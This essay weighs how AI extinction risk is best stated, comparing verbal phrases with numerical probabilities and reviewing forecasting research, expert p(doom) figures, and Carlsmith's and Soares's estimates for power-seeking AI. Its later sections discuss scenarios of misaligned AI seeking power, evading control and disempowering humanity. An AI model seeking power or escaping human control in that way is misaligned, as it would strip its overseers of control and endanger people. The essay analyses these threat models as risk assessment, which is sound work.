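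For this decision, it matters a great deal whether the risk is 10 percent or 95 percent, and very little whether it is 95 or 99. This partly supports Yudkowsky's approach, because a government can already tell from the words "very likely" which side of the threshold his estimate falls on. But a government choosing between two imperfect policies has to know how much risk each would leave. One commenter under the repost remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that left the risk of doom at 50 percent or less, but couldn't find the source. If the commenter remembered correctly, Yudkowsky also has a numerical threshold in mind.

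### What readers hear

Alexander points out that verbal phrases can distinguish only a few levels of probability. An expert might say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would also apply to reaching Pluto, which would take extraordinary luck, and the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new laws of physics. The expert could invent more phrases, but listeners would have to learn what each one means. Whole percentages provide about a hundred levels that everybody already understands.

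Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered in 1951 that people can interpret the same verbal estimate very differently. His office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

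In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent proposed fixed meanings for a handful of phrases. "Probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6. Colleagues he called poets objected that numbers implied a precision the judgements didn't have, and they largely won. Another CIA article from the period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey in which people mostly agreed on the meaning of "probable" and its near equivalents, but disagreed a good deal about other expressions.

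Even Kent's definition of "almost certain" is loose for an argument about extinction. It covers probabilities from 87 to 99 percent, or odds from about 7 to 1 up to 99 to 1.

Kent's essay opens with an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer says there is a new airfield at a certain spot, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that its owners could extend it and might do so. The first statement is a fact. The second is a judgement about something the owners already know, and the third is about a choice they may not have made yet. The extinction claim is most like the third, since it concerns a machine that doesn't exist, but MIRI states it in language at least as strong as the officer used for the second.

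Vague words may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, the officer responsible for the assessment, meant roughly 30 percent. According to an account quoted in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

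These are anecdotes and an old survey, but experiments support the same conclusion. In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 percent. Readers typically gave figures much closer to 50 percent than the definition allows. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and in 2014 the researchers reported the same pattern in 24 countries. If people read MIRI the same way, many will take "very likely to cause our extinction" as a weaker claim than MIRI intends.

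### What rounding costs

Readers can misunderstand verbal probabilities, and forecasters can also lose information by choosing a phrase instead of a number. Friedman and colleagues tested for this loss using 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics from a large tournament. When they replaced the numbers with coarser values that matched common verbal categories, including the phrases recommended for American intelligence analysts, accuracy consistently fell.

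The loss from rounding can be consistent but small, and its relative size depends on where the forecast is on the scale. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events happen 42 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 42 percent gets an average score of 0.244, and rounding up eight points to 50 percent makes that about 3 percent worse. If events happen 2 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 2 percent gets an average of about 0.020, and rounding up the same eight points to 10 percent makes that about a third worse.

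Consistent with this, Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. His co-author Barbara Mellers told the museum that worries about false precision can be reasonable, but that in this case verbal categories discarded the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. The Brier score treats an event and its absence symmetrically, so precision should matter as much near 100 percent, where MIRI's claim falls, as near zero.

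Precision also has a drawback. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals for *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Those who received numerical estimates became less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially the worst forecasters. This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view that untrained people shouldn't be pressed for a p(doom). The researchers thought training might correct the problem, and Yudkowsky has spent much longer thinking about calibration than most of the people he criticizes.

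### From world politics to superintelligence

The tournament forecasters learned within months or a few years whether they had been right, and could adjust. Yudkowsky says invented probabilities lack this foundation, and he is right about probabilities of extinction. Friedman and colleagues showed that good forecasters know more than a phrase can convey, but not that anyone's credence in the extinction claim contains that much information. If a person can't distinguish 95 percent from 99 percent, rounding both to "almost certain" loses no information.

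The tournament does undermine one argument against numbers, that unique events can't have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention a standard reply, that every event is unique in some way and its probability depends on which other events it is grouped with. Each election happens only once, yet people forecast elections well. Uniqueness alone therefore isn't a good reason to refuse to put a number on ASI. A better reason is that no similar event has a known outcome.

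Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars landings, and those more lightly than a weather forecast. He still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He says someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent, and that most people object to that figure because they do know something. They know that the world has survived for a very long time and that most technologies haven't destroyed it, so they should start low. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is. People can state the number they reach after weighing all this without claiming any expertise.

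This argument is persuasive about honesty but much less so about accuracy. Alexander's low starting point comes from grouping ASI with other technologies. Someone who grouped it with the arrival of a much smarter competitor would start higher, and no tournament has tested which grouping is better. Samotsvety's record on impeachments gives some reason to trust its number for a Mars landing, but hardly any to trust a number for extinction.

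The research on how readers interpret probability words applies much better here. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 65 percent will misunderstand a writer who means something higher, whether the subject is rainfall or ASI and whether or not the writer's credence is accurate. So the evidence gives MIRI a fairly strong reason to state a number to describe what its researchers believe, but only a weak reason to think the number would be accurate.

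Karnofsky warns that a number can misdescribe a belief. People often give an unlikely outcome a probability of 1 or 10 percent "just because who knows", although they feel it is practically impossible. He calls these modesty probabilities. The same could happen with high probabilities. A researcher who can't see any way for humanity to survive might put the chance of extinction at 95 percent because a higher figure would look arrogant, and listeners would take the remaining 5 percent as real hope. Karnofsky also admits that the whole approach has little evidence behind it and a thin track record.

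### Ranges and split estimates

Readers can't tell from a single percentage how firmly someone holds it. James Goulding, a commenter on the Slate Star Codex essay, thought this was a good reason to keep using words. If a friend says that their computer has a "fairly small" chance of breaking down this month, the listener understands that it's a guess. If the friend says 0.05, the listener may assume that the figure came from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should say clearly when they have made up a number. Another commenter wanted anyone who invents numbers to check how much the conclusion changes when the numbers change.

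In his later post, Alexander argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. He says words have the same limitation. A person can answer "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and give the same "no" when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind an answer can ask.

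A range conveys some of this without a second question. The person who reposted Yudkowsky's thread prefers "somewhere between X and Y percent" to "probably" or "very unlikely", because people understand those words differently and percentages are a common unit. One participant in *What would your preferred state of the timelines discourse be?*, an online discussion of forecasts for human-level AI, trusts their intuition enough to reject some median dates as unreasonable. But when two nearby values seem equally good and they can't find a way to weigh the reasons for each, they keep both values and everything in between, because choosing one would mean claiming a preference they don't have. This nearly answers Yudkowsky's objection that stating a number requires the mind to be more exact than it is.

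A wide range, such as Harms's 80 to 95 percent, can be good enough to act on. In the calculation above, going ahead at 80 percent would make sense only if success were more than four times as good as extinction is bad. At 95 percent, success would have to be more than 19 times as good. Anyone who would refuse to go ahead at 80 percent would also refuse at 95, so they don't need Harms to narrow his range. A range of 5 to 50 percent would be much less helpful, because many people's decisions would change somewhere inside it.

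The other compromise is to give two estimates. The same LessWrong author wants people to separate the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. The first figure measures how hard it would be to survive superintelligence, while the second also depends on how competently humanity behaves. Suppose someone puts the first risk at 95 percent and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence that way. They put the risk at 10 percent in the other 40 percent of futures, where governments stop the project or researchers find better methods first. Their overall figure is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 10, or 61 percent. A newspaper would need to print both the 95 and the 61 to show how dangerous this person considers present methods and that they have some hope people will choose differently.

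Probabilities of doom by different dates also need to be stated separately. A commenter under *Stop talking about p(doom)* described people who think today's language models won't lead to human-level AI, but that whatever does will be hard to align. These people might give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030.

Splitting the question makes the answer harder to report, because each part adds a figure. In 2021, MIRI's Rob Bensinger sent about 117 people working on long-term AI risk a survey with two questions. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. In 2023 he made a much more detailed chart of people's views, which the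 person who reposted it thought was too complex to be useful except as a one-time survey that takes some effort. The two-question version would fit in a newspaper article, and MIRI's researchers could give their own answers as two ranges.

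## The view that neither numbers nor near-certainty is justified

Some critics would object to ranges as much as to single figures. They agree with Yudkowsky that nobody has a sound basis for assigning a numerical probability to extinction from AI, but they think the same lack of evidence rules out near-certainty.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument against the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that the forecasters can't supply one. Like Yudkowsky, they prefer plain words. They call the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk "admirably blunt",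 though they strongly disagree with its substance.

### No data, theory or track record

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer prices a driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

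A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to how often large ones happen. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. They can make these estimates because an asteroid strike is a purely physical process, but nobody has a comparable model of AI research and the governments overseeing it.

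Skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to another, so a track record may not be enough reason to trust a forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record would not be a good enough reason to start preparing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also show that a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks for a lifetime without anyone noticing. In a simple example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same, except that it never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million risk. This floor affects only about 1 event in 100 and worsens the score only slightly each time, so the difference between their scores is much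 smaller than the variation due to luck. With a floor of ε, the average gap in logarithmic scores is around ε², while the random variation in an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N. The gap therefore becomes visible when N is around 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million forecasts for a floor of 1 percent. With the Brier score, it takes about a trillion.

A track record can't distinguish between very small probabilities, which is a good reason to distrust anybody's estimate of a tiny risk. It also can't show whether someone who says 99.99 percent should have said 99 percent. This problem matters less for MIRI, because a track record can easily show that someone who says 99 percent is right only 80 percent of the time. In that case, 100 such claims would produce about 20 errors instead of one. The difficulty in MIRI's case is finding 100 claims that resemble the extinction claim.

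Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Much like Yudkowsky, they also think that stating a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

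Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they say restrictions would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a commenter on the essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also wanted policies that would help if the risk turned out to be high. This seems right, since ignorance of the risk supports neither "almost certainly" nor "negligible".

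### How far apart the guesses are

In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal suggests that this is partly because people make the numbers up, copy each other, and overrate dangers they have seen in films. Another of titotal's explanations is that probabilities have no natural limits. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and not much more than a billion, but a probability can be a million times too high without looking absurd.

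Even a lot of data may not make an extinction estimate reliable. Researchers compiled data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular mathematical curve. titotal extended the curve to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years, but told readers not to take the figure very seriously. The death tolls in the data span about three factors of ten, and the extrapolation extends the curve by another seven. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate could be 1,000 times smaller.

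The wording of the question can matter even more. In a 2023 survey that titotal quotes, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100, and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

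Most of those graduates had probably never thought much about the question, so people who had studied it might give better answers. The same researchers, at the Forecasting Research Institute, had gathered 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022 for a tournament lasting several months. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Participants could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

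In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the results in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The worried group started at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and largely understood each other's arguments, yet Karger saw "very little convergence". The Forecasting Research Institute's full report gives medians of 20 and 0.12 percent, still more than 150 times apart. The researchers also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might bring the groups together. Participants expected the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

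The groups agreed more on other questions. Both put the chance of "powerful AI", which outperforms people in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields, at around 90 percent by 2100. The worried group saw a 40 percent chance of an AI disaster over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. A disaster meant extinction or the loss of at least half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

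Neither group's median was close to MIRI's position. The estimates aren't conditional on anyone building ASI, but adjusting for this makes little difference. If nearly all the risk comes from powerful AI, and the worried group gives that an 88 percent chance of arriving by 2100, their 25 percent becomes about 28 percent given that it arrives. The comparison is rough because powerful AI is a lower bar than ASI. The forecasts are also more than three years old, and the superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 only a 2.3 percent chance, which is a reason not to rely heavily on their forecasts. Still, at least one group of careful people was badly wrong and stayed wrong after long argument. Someone whose estimate is 95 percent or more needs a reason to think they aren't making the same kind of mistake.

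### The dispute of September 2026

Until September 2026, mostly specialists argued about these numbers. That month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and once worked at MIRI, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

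Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public would take Hubinger's figure for an expert estimate. In the COVID debates, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Hubinger had nothing comparable, and Gold thought Hubinger should have warned people without making up a probability.

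Gold also complained that Hubinger had only graduated from college in 2019, but a longer career wouldn't help if nobody has any expertise in AI extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has decades more experience and puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such estimates is "just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). In an earlier interview, quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton said the chance of an AI takeover was very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. This range excludes the most extreme views on both sides but still allows an estimate of 95 percent.

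Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging experts' answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. Shendruk added that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. This argument is weaker than it sounds, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Shendruk also gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, although Hubinger had said within the next decade, so even a short statement of probability can be misreported within a week.

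Gold would accept a warning in words, which is close to Yudkowsky's position. Shendruk's criticism is harder for MIRI to answer, because it applies to hunches whether or not they are stated as percentages.

Other researchers commented on the risk the same month. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, described it in words rather than numbers, saying he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

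Nanda and Hubinger both gave a lower bound instead of an estimate. Someone can defend "at least 10 percent" without knowing whether the right figure is 15 or 90, as long as they have good reason to rule out 1 percent. "Almost certainly" is also a lower bound, but a much higher one, which makes it much harder to defend.

In October the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tried to judge the question as an outsider in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Gowers sorts the arguments into layers: the first objections that occur to people, the standard replies, the replies to those replies, and so on. He admits that his own objections had mostly come from the first layer, including in a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was recorded in January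 2025 but never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill everyone.

Gowers read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected, but wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation holds whether the risk is 5 percent or 95 percent, though the 0.1 figure is made up. Gowers took the book seriously without adopting its confidence, which is roughly what Harms thinks a non-expert should do.

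### What "almost certainly" commits a speaker to

Someone who calls extinction almost certain has ruled out 50 percent and 80 percent. The phrase ordinarily means above roughly 95 percent, and even Kent's looser definition starts at 87 percent. Declining to give a figure therefore doesn't reduce the evidence the claim needs. Someone who starts at 10 percent can reach 95 percent only with evidence that is 171 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

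A confident phrase can also hide how much evidence the speaker has. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone who has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, might guess that the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But depending on the three unseen faces, the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6. Lohn suggests that experts state three numbers that add up to 1: how strongly the evidence supports catastrophe, how strongly it counts against it, and how much they don't know. A probability of 25 percent could then mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996.

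Near-certainty is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who states a 95 percent probability of doom may have strong evidence for it, with weights of 0.95 for doom, 0.05 against and 0 for ignorance. Or they may be ignorant about nearly everything that matters, with weights of 0.019, 0.001 and 0.98, and state 95 percent because the little they know favours doom by 19 to 1. MIRI's language suggests the first position, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that nobody could be in it yet.

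*On Overconfidence*, another Slate Star Codex essay by Scott Alexander, criticises people who gave human-level AI a one-in-a-million chance this century, but the same standards apply to confidence in doom. In experiments with true-or-false trivia questions, people who said they were 99 percent sure were wrong about 20 percent of the time, and people who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong 5 percent of the time. At Alexander's rate of 25 predictions a page, a forecaster would have to fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with similar predictions and make at most one mistake to justify one-in-a-million confidence. Confidence of 99.9 percent allows one mistake every 40 pages.

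Anyone this confident also has to allow for mistakes in the argument itself. Alexander describes bankers who gave their trading strategy a 1 in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year. It missed them the next year, in the 2007 financial crisis. Let q be the chance that MIRI's argument for extinction contains a serious mistake, and suppose that extinction would still be 30 percent likely if it did. Even if a sound argument would make extinction certain, the overall probability is (1 − q) + 0.3q, which is above 95 percent only if q is below about 7 percent. A reader can find the argument convincing and still be less than 93 percent sure that it contains no serious mistake.

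Disagreement among informed people is another reason for caution. Alexander proposes that two rational people shouldn't both end up 99.9 percent sure of opposite answers. In a LessWrong survey of about 1,400 people, roughly 80 were at least that sure that intelligent aliens exist elsewhere in our galaxy and 170 were equally sure that they don't, so one of the groups was wrong. Hinton and Hubinger know the arguments for doom well and give much lower figures than MIRI's language implies, although their figures are not conditional on anyone building ASI. MIRI would have to explain what the two have missed, or show that the different conditions account for the gap.

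### Confidence without a calculation

MIRI's best reply is that extinction is easy to predict, like an ice cube melting or a novice losing to a strong chess program, and that people can make such predictions without calculating a probability. titotal supports the general point that people can be confident without a number, and is extremely confident that Vladimir Putin won't slip on a banana peel and die next year, despite having no exact probability for it. titotal also imagines a friend, Ed, who knows very little about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 percent, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's attempt at humility makes his estimate about 700 times too high.

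Alexander uses a dartboard to explain why this kind of confidence can be reasonable. Only a very good player can be nearly sure of hitting red if half the board is red, but anyone can if almost all of it is. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction covers almost the whole board, because very few of the goals an ASI might have would leave humans alive.

It is hard to know how much probability to give fatal outcomes, and counting the possible outcomes doesn't settle it. In Alexander's example, about 150 million Americans were eligible to become president in 2015, but Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the next election was much better than 1 in 150 million, because voters don't choose at random from everyone eligible. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, so even if nearly all possible goals would be fatal, it doesn't follow that an ASI would probably have a fatal one. MIRI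 answers that training selects for good behaviour and gives developers little control over the goals that produce it. This may be true, but counting possible goals can't establish it, because it is a claim about how training works.

People can be confident without a calculation when they have seen the same thing happen many times, or when they understand the process well enough to know that the details don't matter. Physicists have both reasons to be confident that ice will melt in hot water. Nobody has built an artificial superintelligence, so MIRI's confidence has to come from understanding the process. If its account of training is correct, extinction could be easy to predict even though nobody can calculate the odds. Readers who can't tell whether that account is correct shouldn't be more confident of extinction than they are of the account.

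## Whether many separate ways to fail justify near-certainty

MIRI's researchers are also confident for a reason that depends less on their account of training. They think so many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive that people will almost certainly get at least one of them wrong. Soares made this argument in July 2022 in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. MIRI expects it to overtake humans by a wide margin almost as soon as anyone builds it. An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several events would cause it, and conjunctive if it requires all of them.

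Soares thinks most possible futures end in ruin and only a narrow range end in survival, and he put the chance of ruin above 90 percent. He was replying to people who had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to follow a narrow path to catastrophe, and that they couldn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

### What has to go right

One of Soares's three groups of conditions is about the state of the world. There has to be some way of using an early AGI that would stop anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading developer has to know about it and accept it. That developer then needs enough time to build the AGI, align it and use it. Soares thinks this very likely means that one organisation is several years ahead, or that all the leading ones are cautious and avoid pressuring each other. Governments also have to stay out of the way, or at least not blunder so badly that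 they stop the developer from doing this.

Another group is technical. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. They have to do much of this work before they have an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until they finish. They also have to be able to work in parallel, because hiring more people won't help much if each step must wait for the one before.

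The remaining conditions are about the organisation that builds advanced AI first. Its teams have to care about alignment in the right way, and its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure. Staff who spot warning signs need enough standing for their colleagues to listen. The organisation also can't split up or leak its methods to less careful competitors.

The conditions, around fifteen in total, fall into three groups, A, B and C. If humanity survives only when A, B and C all hold, then it's doomed if A, B or C fails. "Ruin is disjunctive" and "survival is conjunctive" therefore mean the same thing, and someone who gives both as reasons for pessimism has given one reason.

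The statement also doesn't establish how likely ruin is. If the fifteen conditions are independent and each is 99 percent likely, there is an 86 percent chance that they all hold. That chance falls to 21 percent if each is 90 percent likely, and to less than 4 percent if each is 80 percent likely. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Bensinger concedes that having many separate ways to fail isn't a "knock-down argument" by itself, because a rocket launch also needs many things to go right at once and NASA's launches usually succeed. A rocket with 1,000 critical parts, each 99.99 percent reliable, works about nine times out of ten. Bensinger thinks the framing only helps explain how someone could rationally reach a high probability of doom if enough evidence points that way.

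Soares calls his list a toy model and admits that some of the conditions can substitute for each other. For example, a very good technical solution might save a badly run team. Humanity might also avoid the problem, perhaps by learning to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, though he isn't optimistic about that.

### The same question from the other side

A year earlier, Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had estimated the chance that AI systems of a certain kind cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), he considered systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He listed six premises that would together lead to catastrophe, estimated the probability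 of each assuming the ones before it were true, and multiplied the results. Soares later gave his own figures for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
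| Some that people deploy seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high guesses for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also regarded his 5 percent estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

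These figures aren't directly comparable with MIRI's extinction claim. Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe even if people survive it, and unlike MIRI he includes the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. Assuming they can be built by then raises Carlsmith's original figure to about 8 percent and Soares's to about 81 percent, so most of the disagreement remains.

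### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thinks Carlsmith's low answer came partly from his method. Yudkowsky had named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and his standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made his overall chance at most about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. If his chance at each of the last two had still been 50 percent, his overall chance would have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

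Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes in this kind of forecast. The most important is failing to condition on the earlier stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes him suggesting that when Silver thought about the spring, he was probably still picturing the candidate as he had seemed the previous August, rather than one who had already been winning for months. The second mistake is forgetting that there may be other routes to the same outcome. The third is being reluctant to give very high or very low probabilities, which lets a forecaster make almost anything look improbable by adding stages.

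The multiplication itself is valid, because the probability that A, B and C all happen equals the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, times the probability of C given both. The fallacy is choosing bad numbers for the later terms, or multiplying by a stage that isn't necessary.

Soares's version of the complaint is that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about n stages will give an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That's about 1.6 percent for six stages and 12.5 percent for three, and he found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5 percent was between the two. Carlsmith had also tried a three-premise version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. If the number of stages was driving his answer, fewer stages should have raised it, but the match isn't much of a test because he had tried to make his probabilities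 consistent across the versions.

Soares ran a more informative test on himself. For the three-premise version, he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then predicted that his probabilities for the six-premise version would multiply to a lower figure, and they came to 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign that the fallacy had affected him too, and said his real estimate was higher than both figures.

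Splitting the argument into more stages lowered Soares's estimate by eight points, even though he was watching for this effect. That is small compared with the 64-point gap between him and Carlsmith on the same six premises. Most of that gap comes from disagreements about the world, especially about the third and fifth premises. Soares's overall figure is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and those two premises alone account for a factor of more than 5.

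On the third premise, Soares expects alignment to be too hard to finish between the time one team has a sufficiently capable AGI and the time somebody deploys one, which doesn't require it to be extraordinarily hard. Carlsmith expects researchers to spend years learning about the real problem by working with weaker systems. On the fifth, Soares thinks an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage will usually be able to kill everyone, and that people would waste any warning they got, as he believes they wasted the warning from COVID. Carlsmith replied that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, the backlash could include research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that an event like that might change minds, but thought it wouldn't happen because the AI's ability would have to fall within such a narrow range.

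Carlsmith partly conceded the point about correlation. He was considering raising his 40 percent for the fifth premise, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from AI may be much closer to losing control than he had allowed. Raising it to 60 percent would bring his original total to just under 8 percent.

### Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure than Carlsmith in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He lists five ways humanity could escape and estimates the chance of each, assuming the others haven't worked. Perhaps nobody ever builds dangerous superintelligent agents (10 percent), or ordinary training makes them safe enough (70 percent). Researchers might find better alignment methods (70 percent), or people might catch an AI misbehaving and shut the technology down (60 percent). The AI might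 also be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent). The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. He considers even that risk insane, and higher than a person's chance of dying in a car accident.

He knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and denies committing it. In a passage that Harms quotes in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he says he conditioned on the other stages failing. He also thinks Trump's case was different, because a candidate who passes three stages will very probably pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI might still fail to kill everyone.

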